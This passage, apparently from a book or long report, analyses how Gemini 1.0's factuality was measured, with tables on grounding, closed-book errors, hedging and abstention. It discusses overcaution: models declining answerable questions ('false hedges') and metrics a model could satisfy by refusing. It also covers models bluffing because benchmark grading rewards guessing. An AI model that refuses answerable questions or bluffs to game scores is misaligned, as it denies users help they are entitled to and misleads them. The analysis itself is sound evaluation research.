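Google later helped build a public test that deals with part of this problem. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, other Google teams and the data science platform Kaggle, describes a benchmark in which each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request for a long response. Judges first disqualify any response that does not fulfill the request, then check whether the document fully supports the remaining responses. The list of British bands would probably fail at the first step.

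The judges are AI models, which makes a large test much cheaper than using human raters. Experienced annotators in the AIS study took almost four and a half minutes to judge a summary. At that speed, the roughly 3,500 ratings implied by Google's Gemini figures would take more than 250 hours.

An automated judge may give higher scores to responses from its own family of models, or accept a true fact it learned in training even though the document doesn't contain it. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* combines the verdicts of several judges to reduce bias, and its researchers chose the judging prompts that performed best on a separate test set. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of benchmarks and AI agents, the original judges were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

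The benchmark has 1,719 examples from fields such as medicine, law and finance. The organizers published 860 of them and kept 859 private so developers can't train their models on the whole test.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) presents a broader benchmark for factuality and includes a second version of FACTS Grounding, with the same prompts as the first. The prompts cover answering questions, summarizing and rewriting documents, which overlaps with three of Google's four attribution tasks. People wrote them under instructions to avoid requests that need creativity, expert knowledge, mathematics or an interpretation of the author's intent. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can, for example, draw a sound legal conclusion from a contract.

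The second version uses newer judge models, which may be stricter or more lenient, so a model's score can change between versions even if its responses stay the same.

*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first version's initial results with 83.6 percent. That early score is no guide to how the models of 2026 perform. It also can't be compared with Gemini Pro's 59.7 percent to measure progress since 2023, because the prompts were different and Google's earlier score came from human annotators using AIS.

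## Accuracy when no source is given

When a user asks a question without supplying a document, the model has to answer from what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters. This is called closed-book answering, and Google cites *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) for the definition. In both versions of the report, the goal is that the model "should not hallucinate incorrect information" when it answers such questions.

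Google gives two examples. The answer to the question about India's prime minister is a single name, so the model can get only one fact wrong. The other prompt, which Google calls semi-creative, is "Write a 500-word speech in favor of the adoption of renewable energy". A persuasive speech usually contains figures on costs, jobs or emissions, and the model can invent any of them. The user may not notice, because they didn't ask for any particular fact.

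A model that replies "I don't know" to the question about India meets the goal, because the goal only rules out false answers.

### The two sets of figures

Google reported the inaccuracy rate, which is the share of responses that its human fact-checkers judged factually inaccurate.

| Report | Model | Without factuality tuning | Final version | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December report | Gemini Pro | 7.9% (7% to 9%) | 3.4% (2.8% to 4.1%) | 57% |
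| Revised report | Gemini API Pro | 6.7% (5.8% to 7.8%) | 3.8% (3.1% to 4.8%) | 43% |

The ranges in parentheses are 95 percent confidence intervals, and the last column is calculated from the other figures. Google says in both versions that tuning halved the rate of inaccuracy, which slightly understates the December result and overstates the revised one. If the tuned and untuned responses were independent samples, the December figures are consistent with a true reduction of roughly 46 to 66 percent, and the revised figures with roughly 26 to 56 percent. Tuning very probably reduced errors in both tests, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

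The attribution and hedging results hardly changed between the two versions of the report, but both closed-book figures did, making the improvement smaller. The revision also renames the model from Gemini Pro to Gemini API Pro. Google gives no reason for the new numbers. Assuming simple random sampling, the intervals for the final version suggest about 3,000 ratings in December and about 1,900 in the revision, so the two results probably don't come from exactly the same set of ratings.

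The error rate of below 4 percent depends heavily on the prompts, and Google doesn't say how many were short questions, how many asked for longer texts, or how obscure the facts were. It also gives no closed-book figures for Ultra or Nano from this test.

### Fewer errors without more knowledge

Tuning can lower the inaccuracy rate without adding knowledge if the model learns to decline questions, since a fact-checker would presumably not count a refusal as inaccurate. The invented example below shows three ways a model could go from 79 wrong answers in 1,000 to 34, which matches the December result.

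| Model's behavior | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 921 | 0 | 79 |
| Recalls 45 more facts | 966 | 0 | 34 |
| Declines 45 questions it would have answered wrongly | 921 | 45 | 34 |
| Declines 570 questions at random | 396 | 570 | 34 |

A tuned model could have an inaccuracy rate of 3.4 percent and still be close to useless if it declined most prompts. Google reports neither the share of correct answers on its factuality set nor the share of prompts that the model declined, so readers can't tell from its figures whether this happened. It is unlikely, since Google also trained its reward model on helpfulness.

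Similarly, a speech can become more accurate but less informative if the model writes that solar power "has become much cheaper" instead of inventing a percentage.

An experiment on an earlier Google model shows how large this effect can be. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, the middle of PaLM 2's five sizes, on short factual questions. The model could already answer half of these at least sometimes. One version of the training data gave the true answers to the other half, and another replaced those answers with "I don't know".

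| Training answer for unknown facts | Questions answered | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| "I don't know" | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |

The last two columns are calculated from the researchers' figures. Wrong answers fell by 61 percent, a slightly larger relative reduction than Google reported in December. But correct answers also fell, by almost 7 percentage points, because the model declined some questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. An inaccuracy rate would show the drop in wrong answers but not the loss of correct ones.

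This result shows that training a model on examples of admitting ignorance can produce a reduction of this size. Google included such examples in Gemini's tuning, but the result doesn't show that Gemini improved in the same way.

### Training on facts the model doesn't know

A developer might instead try to reduce errors by adding the missing facts to the SFT data. The main experiment by Gekhman and colleagues suggests that this works poorly and can make the model less accurate on facts it could already recall.

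The researchers first had to establish which facts PaLM 2-S knew. They took questions from a public dataset built on Wikidata, a database of simple facts such as where a place is or who founded a company. For each question, they used ten prompts, each with a different set of four worked examples. With each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

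| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most probable answer correct with every prompt | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Most probable answer correct with some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Most probable answer never correct, but some sampled answers were | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
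| Unknown | No correct answer | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different proportions of Unknown questions, each paired with its true answer. They tested the tuned models on questions outside these sets, so a correct answer had to come from pre-training.

The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. At the best stopping point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference at that stage. After 50 passes, the model had learned every example, and its accuracy on the test questions had fallen. The drop was larger when the training set contained more Unknown examples.

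A simple linear formula described the relationship:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

Here K is the number of Known examples the model has learned divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for Unknown examples. If half of the training set is Unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 40.6 percent when the model has learned only the Known half, and 36.4 percent when it has learned both halves. The fit was close, with an R² of 0.86 (1 would be perfect).

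The damage also spread to other kinds of facts. The researchers tested the model on seven types of question left out of training and found the same pattern, though with smaller effects. For example, learning an unfamiliar fact about where a place is could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. This suggests that the model was learning a general habit of giving answers its knowledge didn't support.

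The damage was clearest when the model was trained only on Unknown examples. With early stopping, it still answered 95.6 percent of HighlyKnown test questions correctly. After 50 passes, it answered only 55.8 percent correctly, although it had answered these questions correctly with every prompt before tuning.

Fine-tuning could also make existing knowledge easier to use. Overall accuracy was 43.6 percent after training on MaybeKnown examples and 40.5 percent after training on HighlyKnown examples. Most of the gain came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was 69.9 percent instead of 60.1 percent. No form of training raised accuracy on Unknown test questions above 3.2 percent. Good examples can therefore make a model more reliable on facts it partly knows, but they can't supply facts that are absent from both pre-training and the examples.

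According to Gekhman and colleagues, *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) similarly found that models tuned on well-known facts were more accurate than models tuned on obscure ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two findings that may explain the damage. First, when a tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, it imitates the responses it was trained on for unknown examples. If those responses were specific names, it will produce a name, and if they were "I don't know", it is more likely to decline. Second, newly learned answers become more probable in unrelated contexts.

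These results matter for Gemini because experts wrote some of its SFT answers. An expert's answer full of correct but obscure facts may teach the model to produce obscure details whether or not it has learned them. Google doesn't say whether it checked its examples against what the model had already learned. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta used these results when tuning Llama 3.

The experiment is limited as evidence about Gemini because it used one model, short answers and a single kind of task, and it tested SFT without RLHF. The researchers note that their method for filtering out unknown facts would need changes to work on long texts, such as Google's example of a speech.

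### Preference training for accuracy

RLHF can in principle avoid some of these problems, because the model learns from its own answers instead of copying a writer's. But someone has to judge which answers are accurate. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study in which professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one short biography, and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. The paper therefore tests two automatic ways to judge accuracy, using Meta's Llama models with about 7 billion parameters.

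In both methods, GPT-3.5 first splits a response into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951". A score for the whole response then comes from one of two sources:

- **Wikipedia.** A small model checks each claim against the relevant article, and the score is the share of claims that the article supports.
- **The model's own consistency.** GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, and a Llama model answers it 20 times. If 15 of the answers agree and no other answer is as common, the claim scores 0.75. The response's score is the average over its claims.

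The consistency method needs no reference text. It relies on the fact that language models tend to repeat an answer they have learned and to vary their answers when they have not learned one. A false answer that a model gives consistently would still score well.

The researchers then compared every pair of responses to the same prompt and marked the one with the higher score as better. The training set covered 296 well-known people, with ten biographies each, and 150 medical conditions, with six questions per condition and six answers per question. That gives at most about 13,000 pairs for the biographies and about 13,000 for the medical questions.

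They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization, or DPO, which doesn't need a separate reward model. Its loss for one pair is:

L = −log σ( β log[ π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ] − β log[ π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ] )

This is the standard reward-model loss with the score r(x, y) replaced by β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability after SFT. Lowering the loss makes the more accurate answer y₁ more probable relative to the less accurate answer y₂.

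Unlike Google, Tian and colleagues counted correct and incorrect claims separately. The table gives the average number of each per response for models based on Llama 2, when asked about people and medical conditions that were not in the training data. For medical answers, a correct claim also had to be relevant.

| Model | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical: correct | Medical: incorrect |
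|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| Meta's chat version, tuned with ordinary RLHF | 19.03 | 6.41 | 9.63 | 5.50 |
| Preferences based on Wikipedia | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |
| Preferences based on consistency | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |

Compared with SFT, training with Wikipedia scores cut errors in biographies by 61 percent and raised the number of correct claims by 40 percent. The model didn't achieve this by writing less, and the people in the test weren't in the tuning data, so it must have made better use of what it already knew. Training on consistency cut errors by about as much but slightly reduced the number of correct claims, so part of that improvement probably came from leaving out doubtful details.

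The consistency method was less dependable elsewhere. On medical questions, it raised the older Llama 1's average number of errors from 6.31 to 6.88, although the number of correct claims also rose. Preference training also had little effect on the medical answers of Meta's finished chat model. Training with scores based on Wikipedia reduced errors only from 5.50 to 5.25 per answer, and correct claims fell by the same amount.

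The researchers used a similar automatic checker for training and for most of the testing, which risked being circular, so they also had people check responses from the Llama 1 models against Wikipedia. These checks confirmed that Wikipedia-based training improved accuracy, from 58.2 to 84.6 percent for biographies and from 66.2 to 83.8 percent for medical answers. However, the automatic checker had exaggerated the medical gain, putting it at 27 points instead of about 18. The tuned models also wrote less conversationally, and some biographies presented accurate facts in an odd order.

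The main result of *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* changed between versions. The 2023 version reported an error rate, measured as a share of all claims, 58 percent lower than that of Meta's chat model in biographies and 40 percent lower in medical answers. The conference version (Tian, 2024) gives reductions of 53 and 50 percent.

The experiment makes it plausible that a reward for factuality reduced Gemini's errors, and not only through refusals. However, Google used human ratings and had to improve many kinds of response at once, while Tian and colleagues trained for two narrow tasks.

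### Checking long answers

Google's single inaccuracy rate is especially uninformative for long texts, because a speech with one wrong date and a speech full of invented facts both count as one inaccurate response. Wei and colleagues (2024) developed a more detailed test, LongFact, with an automatic checker called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator).

According to *HalluLens* (2025), a paper that presents its own hallucination tests, LongFact has two groups of prompts, one about concepts within a topic and the other about particular objects. SAFE uses GPT-3.5 and Google Search to check the responses. The final score, F1@K, combines the share of stated facts that are correct with a measure of whether the response contains as many facts as people want.

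A model can't get a high LongFact score by saying very little, because the score also depends on recall. For example, if people want 50 facts and a cautious model gives 25, all of them correct, its precision is 100 percent but its recall is only 50 percent, so its F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) is 67 percent. The same response would be perfect under Google's inaccuracy rate.

Search also affects what counts as an error. If India elects a new prime minister after a model's training ends, the model may still name the old one. A checker that searches the current web will mark this wrong, even though the training data supported the answer. *HalluLens* uses LongFact to measure accuracy against current information, and a separate test with fixed reference texts, LongWiki, to measure departures from the training data. This matters for tuning because a developer can train a model to invent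 less, but can't use old data to teach it who won a later election.

*HalluLens* also notes that larger models generally did better on LongFact. The revised report's results for Google's smallest models fit this pattern on Natural Questions, a benchmark of short questions that people typed into Google Search. The larger version of Nano reached 83 percent of Pro's score when given retrieved passages, but only 56 percent without them. The smaller version reached 69 and 43 percent. A small model can use a passage fairly well, but it has less room to store facts.

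### Adding search

The most direct way to supply a missing fact is to let the model look it up. In December, Google wrote only that tools "purportedly could boost factuality", but the revised report includes an experiment with tools.

Google fine-tuned an early version of Gemini API Pro to use programming and search as tools. The model writes a short block of code that calls a tool, software runs the code, and the model reads the result before continuing. Google compared this model with the same early version trained without tool-use data.

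| Benchmark | Without tools | With tools | Relative reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.0% | 68.0% | 22% |
| RealTime QA | 39.2% | 70.8% | 52% |

The last column is derived from the scores. Tools helped much more on RealTime QA because its questions are about recent events, which a model can't have learned about if they happened after its training. Many answers in Natural Questions are older and well known, so the model could already answer more than half of the questions from memory.

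These scores count correct answers, unlike the inaccuracy rate, so the model couldn't have improved them by declining to answer. But they come from an early version of Pro, and the model with tools had received additional fine-tuning. The 59.0 percent score also doesn't match the figures for Nano, which imply a closed-book score of about 44 percent for Pro on the same benchmark. The two tests must have differed in the version of Pro, the prompts or the scoring. It would therefore be wrong to combine the tool-use and factuality tuning results into one estimate of Gemini 1.0's accuracy.

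### Later closed-book tests

Researchers have since built harder closed-book tests that count wrong answers separately from unanswered questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions. GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half correctly. The paper leaves open whether a model that improves on short questions will also become more accurate in longer texts.

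In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) describe many problems with the questions, including wrong reference answers, a heavy emphasis on dates, and extreme repetition, with 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They reduced the set to 1,000 questions and accepted a range of values for many numerical answers. At that stage of the revision, accepting these ranges was enough to raise the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 percent.

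FACTS Parametric is the closed-book part of the FACTS suite. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard*, its organizers started with questions that interest many users and kept those that were difficult for models. Wikipedia has to support every answer, so the models have probably seen the facts in pre-training. The answers also have to stay the same over time, so Google's example, "Who is the prime minister of India?", would need to name a year.

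The table shows results on SimpleQA Verified from September 2025, all without search. The share of wrong answers follows from the published figures.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | 28.2 |
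| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 24.6 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1 of the 13 models tested. Google researchers built the benchmark, which is a reason for some caution, but the same model also led on OpenAI's original questions. Models with tools answered almost every question correctly, so the test provides little information about assistants that can search.

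Haas and colleagues deliberately kept difficult questions about obscure facts, such as how many games a particular college basketball player appeared in during one season. So Gemini 2.5 Pro's 43.6 percent rate of wrong answers on their questions doesn't mean that Google's models became less accurate after Gemini 1.0, whose reported inaccuracy rate was below 4 percent.

The ranking also depends on how the test treats unanswered questions. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same F1 score, but Flash answered 69 percent of the questions wrong and Opus 16 percent. If Haas and colleagues had ranked the 13 models by the inaccuracy rate used in Google's Gemini 1.0 report, Claude Opus 4 would have come first, even though it answered fewer than one in five questions correctly.

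## Hedging on questions that cannot be answered

In both versions of its report, Google uses "hedging" to mean acknowledging that a prompt is "unanswerable" instead of inventing a response. This is stronger than the ordinary sense of the word, which is qualifying a claim, as in "I think it was 1961".

Google's examples of unanswerable prompts are questions with a false premise and questions about a supplied text that doesn't contain the answer, followed by "and so forth". Questions about facts the model never learned would also fit the definition, but Google doesn't say whether its training data or its test included them.

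### Three kinds of unanswerable question

For examples of questions with false premises, Google cites *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked several large language models whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, and OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that they are. Asked directly whether tigers lay eggs, it correctly answered no, so it had the relevant fact but didn't use it. The best response here corrects the premise, which helps the user more than "I don't know".

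To recognize that a supplied text doesn't contain the answer, the model has to compare the question with the text. Suppose a user pastes in the three sentences about the Eiffel Tower from the earlier example, which don't name the designer, and asks, based only on that text, who designed the tower. The model has probably learned the name elsewhere, but the instruction rules out using it, so the model should reply that the text doesn't name the designer.

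Unlike an unanswerable question, a question about a fact the model doesn't know has an answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

When building training data, a developer can recognize a false premise or a missing answer by reading the prompt. But the developer has to test each model to find out whether it has learned a particular fact, since Ultra may have learned a date that Nano has not.

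### Training models to reject false premises

Hu and colleagues built a dataset, FalseQA, to find out whether training could stop models from accepting false premises. Twenty annotators wrote 2,365 questions with obvious false premises, such as "When did Zuckerberg start Google?", and explained what was wrong with each. They also wrote a second version of each question, changing as little as possible to make the premise true, so a model can't succeed by learning that strange wording signals a trick.

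The researchers trained several models to label each question as tricky or sound and then respond to it. They also measured how often the models rejected ordinary questions from another dataset. The table shows the results for MACAW, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters.

| Version of MACAW | False premises caught | Ordinary questions wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.7% | 0% |
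| Trained on FalseQA | 88.8% | 12.6% |
| Trained on FalseQA mixed with ordinary questions | 85.6% | 1.4% |

Training on FalseQA alone made the model reject about one ordinary question in eight. Mixing in ordinary questions removed most of these errors and lowered performance on false premises by only about 3 percentage points, but the model's answers to ordinary questions remained somewhat worse than before training. The premises were deliberately easy for people to reject, so the results are little evidence of how the model would handle false premises that only an expert would notice.

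A GPT-3 version that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions shows why both columns matter. Without any examples, it caught 98.5 percent of the false premises, more than any version of MACAW, but it labeled only 53.2 percent of all the questions correctly. Since half of the questions were sound, these figures imply that it labeled about 92 percent of the sound ones as tricky.

### Google's result

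Google's test has no such second column. In the December report, Gemini Pro hedged correctly on 0 percent of the prompts without factuality tuning and on 69.30 percent after the final stage of tuning. The revised report lists the same scores for Gemini API Pro instead. The text of both versions rounds the second score to 70 percent.

Google says only that it used an automatic setup to measure whether models "hedge accurately". It doesn't specify the scorer, the number of prompts, or the proportions of false premises and missing answers. Unlike the figures for accuracy and attribution, the hedging scores have no confidence intervals.

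The December figure gives a weak clue to the size of the set. If it is a simple share of the prompts and the final zero is a real digit, there were at least 114 prompts, the smallest number that can produce 69.30 percent after rounding (79 out of 114). The 95 percent interval would extend about 8 or 9 points on either side with 114 independent prompts, and about 3 points with 1,000. In either case, a rise from zero can't be due to chance.

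The zero is harder to interpret. It is plausible that the earlier version of Gemini Pro never hedged, although the untrained models that Hu and colleagues tested still caught 5 to 9 percent of false premises, and the Gemini baseline had already gone through ordinary instruction tuning.

Google may also have chosen prompts because the model had failed on them, in which case the selection produced the zero. Some of the gain would then be illusory, because a model's responses vary between runs and even an unchanged model might hedge on a few of the same prompts the second time. Google calls all three test sets "challenge sets", but the baseline scores on the other two show that it didn't fill those with failures alone.

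A strict scorer could have had a similar effect. If it looked for a phrase such as "I cannot answer", it would have failed a model that answered "How many eyes does the sun have?" with "The sun doesn't have eyes", which is a good response. Tuning might then have raised the score partly by teaching the model the expected phrase. The scorer was probably not too lenient, since a lenient one would have given the baseline credit for at least a few responses.

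These explanations could all be partly true, and neither version of Google's report shows which are. The tuning almost certainly made Gemini Pro hedge more often on these prompts, but the size of the change on unanswerable questions in general is unknown.

### False hedges

The larger gap is that Google gives no rate of false hedges in either version of its report. A false hedge is when a model declines or hedges on a question it could have answered correctly.

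The zero baseline suggests that the hedging set contained only unanswerable prompts. If it had included answerable ones, a model that never hedged would have been right not to hedge on those and would have scored above zero. On a set of only unanswerable prompts, a model that responded to everything with "I can't answer that" would score 100 percent.

Suppose users send 900 answerable prompts and 100 unanswerable ones. At the rate Google reports, the tuned model would hedge correctly on 69 of the 100. The number of false hedges depends on the missing figure, which is how often the model hedges on answerable prompts.

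| Model's behavior | Correct hedges | False hedges | Share of hedges that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges on 1% of answerable prompts | 69 | 9 | 88% |
| Hedges on 5% of answerable prompts | 69 | 45 | 61% |
| Hedges on 10% of answerable prompts | 69 | 90 | 43% |
| Hedges on everything | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Once the false-hedge rate passes 7.7 percent, most of the model's hedges are mistakes. In general, the share of hedges that are correct is:

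u·h / ( u·h + (1 − u)·f )

Here u is the share of prompts that are unanswerable, h is the rate of correct hedges on those prompts, and f is the rate of false hedges on the rest. If only 10 of the 1,000 prompts were unanswerable, a false-hedge rate of 5 percent would produce about 7 correct hedges and 50 false ones. Even a small false-hedge rate therefore matters a great deal for an assistant whose users mostly ask answerable questions.

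The two errors also affect users differently. A false hedge sends the user to look elsewhere, while a missed hedge leaves the user with a made-up answer that looks real. Someone asking about a drug dose might accept many false hedges to avoid one made-up answer, though someone settling a bet about a film might not.

A developer can estimate the missing rate of false hedges with fairly little effort. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) describes a method in which a model may first reply "UNANSWERED", and a second prompt then forces it to answer the questions it refused. If a forced answer is correct, the refusal was probably a false hedge, although some correct answers will be lucky guesses. Using this method on the prompts that Gemini Pro declined in Google's accuracy test would also have shown how much of the fall in the inaccuracy rate came from declining.

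Google balanced safety refusals against helpful answers in its reward model's training data, but it doesn't say whether it did the same for the hedging examples.

### How Meta taught Llama 3 to decline

Google says that it elicited hedging with "targeted" SFT data and RLHF. It doesn't explain who wrote the hedges or how it chose the prompts. Meta gave a much fuller account of its own method in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The technique, which Meta calls knowledge probing, deals with unknown facts and uses Llama 3 itself for almost every step:

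1. Llama 3 receives a passage of text and writes a factual question about it.
2. Llama 3 answers the question several times.
3. Llama 3, acting as a judge, compares each answer with the original passage and scores its correctness.
4. The judge also scores how informative each answer is.
5. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal to the question.

Suppose a passage states that a small museum opened in 1974. The model is asked when the museum opened and gives four answers: 1968, 1981, 1990 and 1968. All four are specific and wrong, so the question goes into the training data with a refusal. If three of the answers had been 1974, the method would not have produced a refusal, because the model would not have been consistently wrong.

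The informativeness score distinguishes made-up answers from admissions of uncertainty. Neither matches the passage, but a model that already responds with "I'm not sure" needs no correction.

Meta said, citing Gekhman and colleagues, that post-training should align a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. Knowledge probing follows from their finding because it trains the model to decline questions about facts it doesn't know instead of giving it the answers to copy.

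One weakness of the method is that Llama 3 grades its own answers, so its grading errors end up in the training data. The probing also doesn't cover false premises or subjects on which false statements are common in the training text, though Meta collected a limited set of labeled data for the sensitive ones. Meta has published the method, but showing that it works would again require rates of both correct and false hedges.

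### Whether Gemini's hedges matched its uncertainty

Besides answering flatly or refusing, a model can hedge by qualifying its answer. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) tested whether such qualifications match how uncertain a model actually is. The models they tested included all three sizes of Gemini 1.0.

For a short answer with a single claim, they defined faithfulness as:

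faithfulness = 1 − | decisiveness − confidence |

Decisiveness is how likely a reader would think the claim is to be true, judging only by its wording. To measure the model's confidence, the researchers had it answer the same question 20 more times and calculated the share of answers that didn't contradict the original one.

Suppose a model answers that someone was born in 1961, and 10 of the 20 further answers contradict this. Its confidence is 0.5. If it stated the year without hedging, its decisiveness is 1 and its faithfulness is 0.5. If it wrote "it may have been 1961", and readers would take this to mean a probability of 0.5, its faithfulness is 1. The measure also penalizes unnecessary hedging. A model that wrote "it may have been 1961" with a confidence of 1 would have a faithfulness of 0.5.

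The researchers averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally. With this average, a model that never hedges scores 0.5, regardless of its knowledge. The researchers used Natural Questions and PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things.

| Instruction to the model | Questions | Gemini Nano | Gemini Pro | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in one sentence | PopQA | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
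| Answer in one sentence | Natural Questions | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Hedge if uncertain | PopQA | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Hedge if uncertain | Natural Questions | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Hedge if uncertain, with examples | PopQA | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Hedge if uncertain, with examples | Natural Questions | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Without an instruction to hedge, none of the models qualified their answers, and all the scores were close to 0.5. Ultra's 0.70 was the best result in the study, but it fell to 0.53 when the researchers added worked examples of good hedging. Yona and colleagues found only a weak correlation between decisiveness and confidence, even in the best cases. The models sometimes qualified answers they gave consistently and stated doubtful ones without qualification.

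This is compatible with Google's 69.3 percent, because Yona and colleagues calculated their scores only on questions that the models answered, and nearly all of those questions had a single correct answer. A model could decline most questions with false premises and still give an obscure date without expressing doubt. Google's hedging score therefore shouldn't be read as evidence that Gemini Pro signaled its uncertainty in general.

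The study has some limits. Its basic prompt limited answers to at most one sentence, which may have discouraged qualifications. Gemini Ultra also served as the judge, although its confidence judgments correlated closely with the researchers' own (0.97). Confidence here means consistency, which doesn't guarantee accuracy.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that models bluff even after post-training because of how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from declining, so declining is never the best strategy. Of two models with the same knowledge, one that always guesses will rank higher than one that admits uncertainty.

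The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Google's most prominent result for Gemini Ultra was its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test graded the same way.

They propose telling the model how confident it needs to be. The instructions would set a threshold t and a matching penalty for wrong answers:

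penalty = t / (1 − t)

A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering is worthwhile exactly when p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of an answer that is 60% likely to be correct |
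|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The paper mistakenly gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

Many hallucination tests already penalize errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more such tests won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing, so they want to change those benchmarks. They also want the instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering. Otherwise, the size of the penalty determines whether a cautious model outscores a bold one, and neither ranking is obviously right. If the threshold is stated, one model can in principle do best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers.

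One reply is that the cause may be something other than benchmarks. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists the benchmark explanation alongside two others, one of which is human feedback. Raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, and Gemini's reward model learned from human ratings, not from MMLU scores. Benchmarks could still have affected Gemini indirectly, for example if Google used them to choose between versions, but changing their scoring would not change what raters prefer.

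The other account in the same paper rests on a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. This is a weaker objection to training models to hedge, because a model that can't know everything can still decline to answer when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, provided that admitting ignorance doesn't count as one.

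Google's result also shows that a developer can increase hedging even though most benchmarks reward guessing. Google didn't publish Gemini's scores on those benchmarks with and without the factuality tuning, so it is unclear whether the tuning lowered them.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that right-or-wrong rewards discourage hedging. It compares versions of the model Tülu 3 released at successive stages of post-training. SFT and preference training mostly made the model better at declining unanswerable questions, but reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, mainly in mathematics, then made it worse.

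Researchers at Meta built the benchmark from 20 datasets, including FalseQA. It has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, as well as answerable ones. Besides false premises and missing information, it covers questions that nobody can answer, questions of opinion, questions whose answers have changed since training, and unclear requests. In one example, a user says that a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for her dog and asks how much to give. The model can't calculate the dose without the dog's weight.

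The benchmark uses three scores. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, which is apparently what Google measured. Precision is the share of abstentions that are appropriate, shown in the last column of the table on false hedges above. F1 combines the two, as in LongFact. In the false-hedge example, the model's F1 is 0.64 with a false-hedge rate of 5 percent and 0.53 with a rate of 10 percent. A model that hedges on everything has perfect recall but an F1 of 0.18.

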